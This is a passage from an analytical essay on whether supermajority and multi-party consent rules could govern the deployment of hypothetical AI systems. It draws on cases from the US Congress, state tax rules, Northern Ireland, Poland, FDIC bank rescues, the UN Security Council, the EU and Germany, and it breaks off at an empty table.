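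If an extension needs *m* signatures from *n* approvers, any *m* approvers can secretly extend the old rules and any *n* − *m* + 1 can block an extension. Raising *m* therefore makes secret extensions harder but blocking easier. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical remedies for double signing. Chips could prove remotely which rules they were running, although a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's key could be kept in a device that records every signature and blocks conflicting ones.

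Under the basic design, System B might stop in the middle of an attack because diplomats on another continent had missed a deadline. A baseline that allowed existing AI systems to run but blocked research on new ones would keep System B running, but it would also keep System A running. Rules of this kind suit a treaty about who may develop powerful AI better than a dispute over how one government uses it.

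Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a blunter version in January 2025, in which industrial-scale AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from each of three international bodies. The signatures would work for all such chips or none, so the bodies could not shut down one country's data centres and spare another's. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) describes the aim as a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

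Any one of the three bodies could impose that pause within a week by doing nothing. This might be the right default in extreme danger, but it would be a bad one for ordinary deployments. If System B needed the same chips, it would stop along with everything else, and exempting it would break the all-or-nothing rule that keeps the scheme fair.

### Harm within hours and renewal by habit

An expiry date doesn't help if the harm is complete before the date arrives. A mistake by System B could black out a region within seconds, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once strangers have copied it. In such cases, tests and hard limits on what the software can do have to be in place beforehand. Penalties afterwards may also make a deployer more careful. Ackerman proposes full compensation for innocent people detained in an emergency, and a government could owe the same to anyone System A wrongly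 accused.

The opposite problem is a temporary permission that becomes routine. When Ackerman wrote in 2004, Israel had been under a state of emergency since its creation, because its parliament can renew one by simple majority for up to a year at a time, as many times as it likes. El Salvador declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022 and has extended it repeatedly, according to The Recursive. If each quarterly renewal has a 99 per cent chance of passing, a permission has an 82 per cent chance of lasting five years.

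Rising thresholds make renewal harder, but they won't end a deployment that both parties now treat as routine. Legislators could ask for new evidence at each renewal, including how many attacks the system had prevented and how many innocent people it had flagged. They could also require the agency to switch System A off for a month before each vote and compare the results, but nobody should try this with System B while intruders are still in the network.

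## Whether supermajority rules in legislatures block bad decisions

A threshold is a good filter if the proposals it blocks are worse than the ones it lets through. This is hard to check because, as with Total Information Awareness, people rarely find out what a blocked proposal would have done.

Occasionally it becomes clear later whether blocking a bill was right. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make lynching a federal crime, and southern senators killed it with a filibuster. Congress did not enact such a law until 2022, when hardly anyone still defended blocking it. Cases where blocking a bill was right are harder to identify, because the harm it prevented never happened.

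A high threshold may also discourage people from making proposals at all. Sixteen US states require more than a simple majority of legislators to raise taxes. Lee (2019) found that from 2013 to 2015, legislators in these states proposed an average of 4.8 bills to raise revenue, compared with 7.1 in other states. The rule might have caused that gap, or these states might have been less willing to raise taxes anyway. Places that adopt supermajority rules differ from places that don't, so comparing them can make an effect of voters' preferences look like an effect of the rule.

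### The 60-vote rule in the US Senate

The filibuster can delay a bill even when it has the 60 votes it needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that sixteen senators must file a motion for "cloture", which limits debate. The Senate usually votes on the motion two session days later. If it passes, opponents can still use up to 30 more hours. They can do this twice, once before the Senate takes up the bill and again before it votes on the bill. A few determined senators could therefore delay permission for System B for about a week even if 90 colleagues supported it. If nobody objects, the Senate can skip these steps and vote within minutes.

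The exceptions do not depend on how risky a decision is. The exempt budget bills go through reconciliation, which limits debate in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* lists major tax laws passed this way in 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2025. A party can therefore rewrite much of the tax code by itself but needs votes from the other party to authorise a minor piece of software.

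Nominations also need only a majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes how senators reinterpreted their rules in 2025 to let a majority confirm many nominees at once, though not judges. If dozens of AI systems were waiting for votes under O'Keefe's plan, a majority might be tempted to approve them in batches too.

Nobody can count how many bills the 60-vote rule stops, because a majority leader who expects a filibuster may never call up the bill, and supporters may accept changes they dislike to avoid one. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee instead tracked the majority parties' own legislative priorities since the 1980s. When one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, they blamed the filibuster for only about a third of the failures. Most of the others failed because the party's own members disagreed.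 This fits Krehbiel's finding that gridlock is normal even under one-party control, and suggests that abolishing the rule would let fewer additional bills pass than either its critics or its defenders expect. A bill on System A might still be among them if the governing party were united.

The filibuster's future depends on the next Senate. Roll Call reported that President Trump pressed Republicans to abolish it so they could pass a voter ID bill. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January. They will therefore need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. Some Democratic senators want to reform the rule, while others value the debate it encourages and the power it gives the minority.

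Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that filibuster reform might achieve little before 2029, because the president could veto any bill a Democratic majority passed. The veto would also act as a cross-party check on System A, since an ordinary bill needs support from both parties while a Republican president faces a Democratic Congress, with or without the filibuster, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. The filibuster would matter much more if one party won the presidency and both chambers in 2028.

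### Four votes on war and surveillance

Congress has voted on several security measures whose consequences we now know. The table shows whether four of them would have passed under two stricter rules if no member had changed their vote.

| Measure | House | Senate | Two thirds in both chambers? | Majority of each party in both chambers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, 1964 | 416–0 | 88–2 | Yes | Yes |
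| Gulf War authorisation, 1991 | 250–183 | 52–47 | No | No |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | 357–66 | 98–1 | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq war authorisation, 2002 | 296–133 | 77–23 | Yes | No |

The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution let President Johnson take "all necessary measures" against attacks on US forces in Southeast Asia. North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, on 2 August 1964, and the administration reported a second attack two days later. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the ship had been on a routine patrol and that the navy had no part in South Vietnamese raids on the same coast. In fact, the United States had helped plan the raids, and the *Maddox* was gathering intelligence. Within hours of the supposed second attack, the commander on the scene cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful. Congress passed the resolution on 7 August without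 knowing any of this.

Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that the second attack never took place and that officials had presented the intercepted messages selectively. The agency released his study in 2005, after the resolution had served as the legal basis for a war in which some 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died.

Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who voted no, had received a tip from someone at the Pentagon that the official account was misleading. The 88 senators who voted yes relied mostly on that account. A higher threshold would have added nothing because the extra votes would have been based on the same evidence, as with the five reviewers who all read the deployer's tests.

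Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks. A House committee had unanimously approved a narrower bill, but House leaders replaced the text shortly before the vote, and many members had no time to read the new version. Years later, the government persuaded a secret court that one section of the act allowed it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013. A federal privacy board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the act had never authorised it. Other parts of the act have a better reputation, such as those that helped intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information, so the act as a whole was not clearly a false approval.

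Congress voted on Iraq in October 2002, less than four weeks before an election. The administration argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A classified intelligence estimate supported most of this, but it also recorded dissent, including from Energy Department specialists who doubted that some aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. Members could read the full document in a secure room, but few did. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

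The authorisation had the support of more than two thirds of each chamber, so a two-thirds rule would not have stopped it. Requiring a majority of each party would have, because House Democrats opposed it by 126 to 81, although some of them might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive.

Members had far better information about the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq had openly invaded Kuwait five months earlier, and Congress had held long public hearings on whether to fight or give sanctions more time. Several senators did repeat misinformation about Iraqi soldiers taking babies out of incubators. The story came from a girl who turned out to be the Kuwaiti ambassador's daughter, and investigators later found little to support it, but the case for war did not depend on it. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in about six weeks. Fewer than 150 Americans died in battle, although some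 opponents had predicted thousands. Iraqi deaths were much higher. Senators who opposed the war could have used the 60-vote rule to block it, but their leaders had agreed to hold a vote.

If the 1991 approval was right and the other three were wrong, majority rule produced three mistakes out of four. A two-thirds rule would have produced four, because it would have blocked only the Gulf War. Requiring a majority of each party would have produced three, because it would have blocked both wars with Iraq. Readers who think that sanctions would have worked in 1991, or that the Patriot Act was justified, will get different totals. Four votes are too few to rank the rules, but they provide no evidence that a high threshold selectively blocks bad proposals.

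The Senate was more cautious when some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, which Congress had set to expire, came up for renewal. On 16 December 2005, only 52 senators voted to end debate on extending them. That morning *The New York Times* had revealed that the government was listening to some calls without warrants, and Senator Chuck Schumer said the news had greatly influenced his vote. Congress renewed most of the powers the following March, with modest new safeguards.

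The same 60-vote rule protected surveillance in November 2014, when a bill to end bulk collection failed with 58 votes. A similar bill passed by 67 votes to 32 the next June because the underlying surveillance power had just expired. Senators who wanted to restore any version of it now needed 60 votes themselves, so they had to accept limits.

### Taxes in the US states

State tax rules offer more data than votes on war, because many states have them and adopted them at different times. Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, tried to separate the rule's effect from voters' attitudes. In Knight's model, legislatures adopt the rule when a pro-tax party runs them, to limit their own leaders' control of the agenda. If so, a simple comparison of states with and without the rule understates its effect. Knight first compared each state with itself over time, then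 used differences in how hard state constitutions are to amend, which affect whether a state adopts the rule but should not otherwise affect taxes.

Knight concluded that supermajority rules significantly reduced taxes. The Badger Institute, which was arguing for such a rule in Wisconsin, puts the reduction at 8 to 23 per cent of the tax rate.

Later results are less consistent. Soomi Lee's *The Effect of Supermajority Vote Requirements for Tax Increase in California* (2014) compared the state with a synthetic control, a combination of other states that stands in for a California without the supermajority rule. From 1979 to 2008, California's taxes, excluding property tax, averaged $1.44 lower per $100 of personal income, or 21 per cent of the tax burden. The effect began immediately but weakened over time. Across 47 states, Lee found that the tax burden fell at first but began rising again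 after about 12 years.

*Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?* (Lee, 2021) found that higher fees do not account for this recovery, although they are a common explanation because raising fees often takes only a majority. Fees rose in all 50 states, whether or not they had a supermajority rule. Some legislatures did get around the requirement in other ways. In 1993, for example, Louisiana's legislature could not get the two-thirds vote needed for a tax increase, so it let a separate public body suspend a sales tax exemption, which took fewer votes.

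Hankins (2022), in *Revisiting the effect of supermajority requirements on fiscal outcomes*, casts doubt on whether supermajority rules affect state budgets at all. Many comparisons assume that states with the rule would otherwise have followed the same fiscal trends as other states. Hankins found that this assumption fails, and that when each adopting state was matched with similar ones, the rule had no robust effect on revenue or spending. Lee, Borcherding and Kang (2014), in *Public Spending and the Paradox of Supermajority Rule*, found that spending rose after states adopted supermajority rules. They suggest that leaders who need more votes have to fund more projects to win them.

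Total revenue is a poor measure of whether a supermajority rule blocks bad taxes, because a lower tax is not necessarily a better one. Under Buchanan and Tullock's theory, a higher threshold should stop a majority from exploiting a minority but let through measures that benefit nearly everyone. *Majority Rule versus Supermajority Rules* (Heckelman and Dougherty, 2010) tested this prediction on data from all 50 states between 1970 and 2008. Consistent with the theory, taxes aimed at narrow groups were lower where the threshold was higher, while broad taxes showed no such pattern.

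This is the best evidence in favour of the filter, since System A could also benefit one group at another's expense. However, it comes from the kind of comparison that Hankins criticises. The groups who pay a narrow tax also know that it affects them and can lobby against it, unlike the people whom System A might select for investigation.

### School buildings and the California budget

Referendums on school buildings show more clearly what a threshold blocks. In Washington State, a local bond for school construction needs 60 per cent of the vote. Crosscut's *Will WA ever end supermajority law for school construction bonds?* (2024) reports that voters passed 143 bonds from 2013 to 2023, while another 114 won a majority but fell short of 60 per cent. The rule stopped 44 per cent of the bonds that won a majority.

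Those bonds were not necessarily worse than the successful ones. Proposition 39 lowered California's threshold from two thirds to 55 per cent in 2000. *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025) uses 7,511 bond elections in eight states to estimate what would have happened without that change. In its preliminary results, schools would have invested substantially less, and student achievement would have grown 19 per cent less. House prices would have grown about as much as they did, so the extra taxes do not seem to have made districts less attractive to buyers.

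The higher threshold would have reduced spending but hardly changed the types of project, so it would have done little to weed out those voters liked least. Voters prefer more classrooms, while school officials prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. These results are simulated, and Milyo (2025), commenting on the paper, notes that states rarely change their rules and that few have the necessary data from before 2000.

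A lower threshold can encourage officials to ask for more. *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* found that California's officials proposed larger taxes after the threshold was lowered. These proposals won less support from voters but doubled approved spending. The increase was concentrated in more racially diverse areas, where it closed a gap in funding. Similarly, if Congress lowered the threshold for System A, agencies would probably propose broader versions, and Congress would probably pass some versions that would previously have failed.

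California's two-thirds rule for the state budget lasted from 1933 to 2010. At first it applied only in exceptional cases, as a limit on rapid spending growth. California Choices' *Proposition 25 (2010)* describes how a later amendment, presented as removing obsolete provisions, deleted the spending limit, so the two-thirds vote applied to nearly all appropriations outside public education.

California's legislature met its 15 June budget deadline only five times between 1980 and 2010, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2010). George Skelton's Los Angeles Times column *Sacramento lawmakers aren't fooling anyone with California's budget charade* (2023) describes members holding out for projects in their districts, contractors going unpaid and state workers receiving IOUs. In 2010 the state had no budget until 8 October.

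That November, voters approved Proposition 25, which let a simple majority pass the budget and stopped legislators' pay if they missed the deadline. The two-thirds rule for taxes stayed. Legislators now pass an outline on time and settle the details over the summer. In June 2026, for example, Democrats approved a placeholder budget of almost $356 billion, Government Technology reported. Republicans lost most of their influence over the budget. Their leaders used to take part in budget talks, but since the change the governor and the majority's leaders have negotiated without them, according to CalMatters (2021).

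The lower threshold probably helped, but other things changed in the same few months. Legislators could now lose their pay, and a Democratic governor replaced a Republican, ending divided government. *Late Budgets* (Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen, 2012) found that 23 per cent of state budgets were late between 1988 and 2007, mainly because of divided government and changes in the economy. The Tax Policy Center concludes from such research that supermajority rules delay budgets less than critics claim and restrain spending less than supporters claim.

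### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement largely ended three decades of violence between unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other, and certain decisions, including the budget, need "cross-community support", which requires consent from both unionists and nationalists.

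A proposal can win that support in two ways. Parallel consent requires a majority of all members voting, a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. A weighted majority requires 60 per cent overall and at least 40 per cent of each bloc. The table applies both formulas to the Assembly elected in 2022, assuming that all 90 members vote.

| Formula | Votes needed in total | From 37 unionists | From 35 nationalists |
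|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel consent | 46 | 19 | 18 |
| Weighted majority | 54 | 15 | 14 |

The 18 members who belong to neither bloc count only towards the total. Under the second formula, a proposal can pass even if most unionists oppose it, as long as 15 support it. But the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had 25 of the 37 unionists, and Sinn Féin had 27 of the 35 nationalists, so either party could block a proposal under both formulas.

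Any other decision needs cross-community support if 30 members sign a "petition of concern". The negotiators meant this to protect each community from the other. For years the DUP had 38 seats and could sign a petition by itself. Members submitted 33 petitions in the 2007–11 Assembly and around 115 in the next, most of them from the DUP. The later figure overstates the number of disputes, because members could submit a separate petition for each amendment to a bill.

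Many of these petitions had little to do with protecting one community from the other. In November 2015 a narrow majority voted for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it. Earlier that year, nationalists used a petition against cuts to welfare benefits, which contributed to a budget crisis and led the British Parliament to make the changes instead. Parties also used petitions to shield their own ministers from criticism. In December 2016, members voted by 39 to 36 to exclude the DUP first minister, Arlene Foster, over a mismanaged energy subsidy, but the motion failed for lack of unionist support. If a party could veto both System A's approval and an inquiry into how its own minister had used the system, the rule would protect ministers who abused the system as well as the people they could harm with it.

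The appointment of the justice minister is a more encouraging example. Control over policing and the courts was so sensitive that the Assembly did not receive it until 2010, and the minister needs cross-community support. The post has usually gone to the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither bloc. Mutual vetoes led to a compromise both sides could accept. Two parties in Congress might similarly agree to let a neutral body run System A.

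Northern Ireland had no functioning government for a few months in 2000, from October 2002 to May 2007, from January 2017 to January 2020, and from February 2022 to February 2024. These gaps add up to almost ten of the first 24 years of devolved government. The largest unionist and nationalist parties must share the two top posts, so either can bring down the government by resigning, as Sinn Féin did in 2017 and the DUP did in 2022. The voting formulas were not the main cause of the gaps. During the 2017–2020 gap, the British Parliament legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland. Few other legislatures have a higher legislature that can make decisions when they cannot.

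A 2022 British law made petitions harder to use. The 30 signatures must now come from at least two parties, and members must confirm the petition after a 14-day wait. Petitions can no longer block action over a member's misconduct or stop a bill at its first main vote. These limits would suit a consent rule for System A, but the 14-day wait would be far too long for System B.

### The liberum veto in Poland

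The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth went further and gave every member of its parliament, the Sejm, a veto. Under the *liberum veto*, one deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Deputies had long tried to reach unanimity by persuading objectors to give way. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its deadline, and his colleagues accepted that his objection ended it.

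Around 150 Polish-Lithuanian parliaments met between 1573 and 1763, and about a third passed no laws. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, only one passed any. A session could agree on money for the army and then lose it because one member objected to an unrelated measure.

Historians disagree about how much the veto explains the country's fall. In an older view, it left the state too weak to resist Russia, Prussia and Austria, which divided its territory between 1772 and 1795. Others regard it more as a symptom. Deputies who broke up a session often acted for a great landowner or a foreign court, and landowners with private armies could have obstructed the king under any voting rule. The veto was at least useful to the Commonwealth's enemies. Russia forced the Sejm to preserve it in 1768, and reformers abolished it only in 1791, four years before the state disappeared. An international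 agreement on AI would face a similar danger, because a hostile government might get its way by influencing one approver, without persuading the others.

### Fear and false information

The rules in these legislatures mostly stopped proposals that already divided the parties. Some of those proposals were harmful, but the 1922 anti-lynching bill and many school bonds were not. A proposal for System A in ordinary times would probably divide the parties too, so a cross-party rule might well block it. After a terrorist attack, the same proposal could attract a broad majority, as the Patriot Act did.

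Fear and false information both produce such majorities, but they call for different remedies. In 2001, members knew the essential facts about the attack but were too rushed to examine the law. An expiry date helped because they were calmer by the time it arrived. In 1964, members were much less panicked, and the main problem was a false report. The resolution had no fixed end date, and Congress took more than six years to repeal it, but even an early expiry would have achieved little while officials still controlled the evidence. Senator Morse had his own source, and O'Keefe's minority staff could give the opposition one for System A.

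## How bodies that need broad agreement act in a crisis

Congress took six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, but the operator of a failing power grid needs a decision within hours. Some bodies that require broad agreement have acted almost that fast. The best-documented cases are US bank rescues that several authorities must approve, because Congress's auditors review those decisions afterwards.

### The bank rescue of March 2023

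The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures US bank deposits up to $250,000. Since 1991 it has had to handle each bank failure in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so customers with larger deposits may lose money. The "systemic risk exception" waives this requirement when following it would seriously harm the economy. According to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, the FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve Board must each recommend the exception by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

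Approving a rescue takes two thirds of the FDIC's board, which is four votes when all five seats are filled. No more than three members may belong to the same party, so a full board cannot approve a rescue with one party's votes. Vacancies can remove this protection. If only three members were in office and all came from one party, two votes would be enough.

On Friday 10 March 2023, California closed Silicon Valley Bank after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. About 88 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. The FDIC tried to sell the bank over the weekend and received two bids, according to Fox Business' *FDIC official says agency was slow to sell failed SVB*. One lacked the approval of the bidder's own board, and the other would have cost the FDIC more than liquidating the bank. Officials ran out of time to complete a sale before Asian markets opened.

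Meanwhile, staff at the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and a third regulator gathered live figures on withdrawals from other banks. The FDIC's lawyers sent drafts of the recommendation to the Treasury and the other agencies whose heads sit on the FDIC's board. On Sunday, New York closed a second bank, Signature.

The FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023) shows that the board met that Sunday from 5:03 to 5:17 p.m. Two of the five members were attending their first meeting. Nobody asked a question, and the vote was unanimous. The chairman noted that all the members had been able to read the papers beforehand and had already agreed to change one "may" to "will", so any real deliberation had happened before the meeting. The Federal Reserve Board was also unanimous, and the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, approved the exception the same day. The Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) then announced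 that they would protect every depositor in full.

The process took about two days. GAO concluded that the rescue probably helped prevent further instability. However, the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending programme at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the expected cost at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC is recovering from 110 other banks. It adds that the two failures alone posed little risk to the economy, and that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals without help.

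Staff told the FDIC's board that a third bank, First Republic, had lost about $25 billion in deposits on the Friday and might not survive. It lasted until 1 May, when the FDIC sold it without using the exception. Officials may have overestimated the danger in March, or the March rescue may have given First Republic seven more weeks.

### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

Regulators first used the exception for Wachovia, the fourth-largest US bank at the time. On 25 September 2008, the FDIC had let another large bank, Washington Mutual, fail without protecting all its creditors. The FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis* records that Wachovia's depositors withdrew about $5.7 billion the next day. Wachovia told its regulator that it could not pay the bills due on Monday morning.

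The FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, was reluctant to intervene. According to the FCIC, the commission that investigated the crisis, the Treasury pressed for a rescue and the White House chief of staff phoned Bair to support one. The Treasury also promised to cover the government's losses, which won over Bair and another board member. Before markets opened on Monday, the board voted to help Citigroup buy Wachovia. Bair told the board that she had "acquiesced", partly because the law gave several decision-makers a say.

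That remark shows a weakness in rules with several approvers. Each approver is supposed to be a separate check, but can treat the others' support as a reason to set aside a doubt. The officials also wanted to know which investors would benefit from the rescue, but could not find out in time. By Friday another bank, Wells Fargo, had agreed to buy Wachovia without the FDIC's help. The FDIC never had to provide the assistance it had promised, though the promise may have kept Wachovia open until the better offer arrived.

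Four more requests followed within six months. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) found that both boards supported all five, but that the Treasury secretary formally approved only three.

| Rescue | Treasury secretary's approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, September 2008 | At the time of the announcement | The FDIC never had to help |
| Guarantees for banks in general, October 2008 | At the time of the announcement | Many banks used them |
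| Citigroup, November 2008 | Nearly two months after the announcement | The guarantee never paid out |
| Bank of America, January 2009 | None | The bank paid $425 million to cancel the plan |
| Purchases of troubled loans, March 2009 | None by April 2010 | The programme never got past a pilot |

The FDIC's board met about Citigroup at 10:04 p.m. on a Sunday, according to the FDIC's *Notice of Agency Meeting* (2008). The government announced at 11:00 that it would share losses on $306 billion of assets, but the Treasury secretary did not sign the approval until January.

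GAO objected that an announcement could reassure markets as effectively as a formal approval, but without triggering the duty to record reasons or notify Congress. The cancellation fee Bank of America paid reflected the benefit it had already received from the announcement. Announcing an AI deployment could have a similar effect. If a government announced that System A would soon search everybody's records, some critics might fall silent before anyone had consented to it.

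The general guarantees also stretched the rule by covering healthy banks as well as the troubled ones for which Congress had designed the exception. GAO questioned whether the law permitted this. In 2010, Congress restricted the exception to banks that had already failed.

### Proof of speed or proof of pressure

Supporters of consent requirements can point out that members of two parties, on two separate boards, reached a decision over one weekend. They also kept some control afterwards. *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Proposed Changes* (Hill, 2023) explains that Hill wanted the two-thirds rule to apply to the sale of the failed banks too. The chairman agreed, and Hill thought the extra votes did not impede the sales. Banking Dive reported that another board member, Rohit Chopra, worried that a four-member board might deadlock over such a sale.

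Both boards have approved every request they have voted on, which reflects less well on them. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers". Some members may also consent for reasons other than the legal test, which is whether the economy would suffer serious harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the board member Jonathan McKernan voted yes in 2023 because he thought it was the only way to preserve the banks' businesses for a buyer. McKernan later said, in *Statement by FDIC Board Member Jonathan McKernan on First Republic Bank*, that any use of the emergency powers should be approached sceptically.

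Six episodes are not much evidence, however. A board that refused one request in five would still approve six in a row 26 per cent of the time. Staff are also unlikely to request a vote they expect to lose. The board never voted on protecting Washington Mutual's creditors, which was in effect a refusal. Neel Kashkari, a Treasury official, told the FCIC that letting them lose money was a mistake at such a dangerous moment, while Bair and the Federal Reserve's top lawyer defended the decision.

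The record is good evidence that several bodies could approve System B quickly, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse System A if their own staff warned that refusing would lead to disaster the next day. Later review can make officials more careful. Congress recently expanded it by requiring the failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision and by widening the scope of GAO's review. An agency that deployed System A in an emergency could similarly be required to explain to Congress why it had not prepared a safer alternative.

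### The UN Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, which are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. An abstention does not count as a veto, so a resolution can pass with nine votes in favour and six abstentions, or fail with 14 in favour and one permanent member against. Abstaining is useful in a crisis because it lets a government allow something to happen without endorsing it.

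Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. On 29 November it authorised force if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January, with 12 votes in favour, Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining. Authorising force took almost four months partly because members disagreed, but also because the United States was still moving troops to the region and other governments wanted to give sanctions time to work. The United States also put pressure on Council members, and cut aid to Yemen after its vote.

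In early 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain sought the UN Security Council's explicit backing for an invasion of Iraq. UN inspectors in Iraq had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and said they needed some more months. The sponsors could not get the nine votes they needed, and France threatened a veto. They withdrew their draft on 17 March and invaded within days. They argued that earlier resolutions gave them enough authority, but most international lawyers disagree.

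The UN Security Council's reluctance to authorize the Iraq war looks wiser than Congress's vote for it in October 2002. Weapons inspectors probably helped by giving Council members evidence that did not come from Washington or London. But the Council could not stop the United States, its most powerful member, from invading without its consent. A company or government that already controls a finished AI system could also act without consent, which is why MacAskill wants to divide the models among several countries.

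A permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto to protect an ally. Russia did this during Syria's civil war, vetoing more than 15 resolutions on Syria between 2011 and 2023, often together with China. In February 2012, 13 of the council's 15 members supported a plan for a political transition, but it failed.

The Council did agree on one major measure. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then negotiated a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the Council adopted it unanimously 37 days after the attack. The threat of strikes had made failing to agree much worse for Russia. The plan did not fully succeed, because Syria used sarin again in 2017.

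UN investigators blamed the Syrian government for that second attack, and weeks later Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. A member with a veto can block action on evidence it dislikes and also shut down the body that produces it. Neither party in Congress should be able to close O'Keefe's proposed research office by withholding a periodic renewal.

Another measure with an expiry date gave Russia further leverage. From 2014 the Council allowed aid convoys to enter Syria at four border crossings without the government's permission, but the arrangement needed regular renewal. Russia used the renewal votes to reduce the crossings to one by 2020, and the mandate lapsed after another Russian veto in July 2023.

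### Unanimity in the European Union

The EU normally needs the agreement of all 27 governments for foreign policy decisions, including sanctions, though a government can abstain and let the others proceed. The EU still responded quickly in February 2022. Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine on 21 February, and the EU adopted sanctions two days later. After the full invasion began on 24 February, it added two more rounds in about a week. Officials had spent weeks preparing options with the United States and the United Kingdom.

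Agreement slowed as the measures became more expensive for particular members. The European Commission proposed a ban on Russian oil on 4 May 2022, and governments adopted it on 3 June, after Hungary won an exemption for pipeline oil. In the summer of 2025, Slovakia held up another sanctions package for weeks while it sought assurances about a separate plan to end imports of Russian gas.

The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless every member government renews them. In late 2025, a single refusal at the January renewal could have released about €210 billion of frozen Russian central bank assets. On 12 December the governments moved the freeze to a different legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is meant for serious economic difficulties and requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against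 the move, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called it unlawful.

The change made the freeze continue by default, so one country could no longer end it by refusing to renew it. Defenders of the change argued that releasing the money would prolong the war and damage Europe's economy. That may well be true, but most important foreign policy decisions have economic effects, and a majority could use the same argument to avoid many vetoes. South Africa's government likewise relied on a law that was easier to use during the pandemic. An agency that could not get consent for System A as a policing tool might try to present it as an anti-fraud measure.

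The new legal basis did not remove every veto. A week later, EU leaders failed to agree on using the frozen assets to back a loan to Ukraine, largely because Belgium, which hosts most of the assets, feared it would be liable if Russia sued. They decided to borrow €90 billion instead and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. One part of this plan still needed unanimity, and in February 2026 Hungary blocked it, along with a new sanctions package, in a dispute over an interrupted oil pipeline through Ukraine. The dispute had little to do with the merits of the loan, but it delayed the loan by about two months. Hungary dropped its objections in April, after the oil was flowing again and Orbán had lost an election.

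### Parliamentary approval in Germany

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, before it sends armed forces into operations abroad. The Bundestag decides by simple majority and can accept or reject a request but not amend it. If danger is imminent, the government may act first, but it must then seek approval promptly and bring the troops home if the Bundestag refuses.

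On 26 February 2011, as civil war began in Libya, two German military aircraft carrying armed soldiers flew to a desert oil facility and evacuated 132 people, 22 of them German. The mission was over within hours. The government never asked the Bundestag to approve it, maintaining that a humanitarian rescue did not need consent, and the Green parliamentary group took the case to court.

In 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled that the consent requirement applied to the mission, whatever its purpose, because soldiers might have had to fight. But the government had been entitled to act at once, and it did not need approval afterwards because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could influence it. It did have to inform the Bundestag promptly and in detail. The court also held that judges may fully review whether a danger was imminent.

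This approach would suit System B, which might defeat an attack before legislators could meet. But a short deployment of System A would end without a vote, although its list of suspects would remain. An AI law could therefore require a vote even after the deployment ends, for as long as the agency keeps the results.

Even when the Bundestag does vote, it may have little left to decide. German evacuation flights from Kabul began on 16 August 2021, the Bundestag approved them on 25 August, and they ended the next day. The Bundestag has never refused a request to deploy troops, probably in part because governments don't ask for missions they expect to lose. One vote was close in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a request to send troops to fight terrorism with a vote of confidence in his government and won by two votes. Members of the governing parties who opposed the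 mission had to choose between voting against it and keeping their government in office. An AI law could forbid governments from combining a request for consent with a confidence vote.

### Why some decisions were fast

The table measures each delay from the event that prompted the decision, except for the frozen assets, where it runs from the Commission's proposal.

| Case | Consent needed | Time taken | Outcome | Was the rule bypassed? |
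|---|---|---|---|---|
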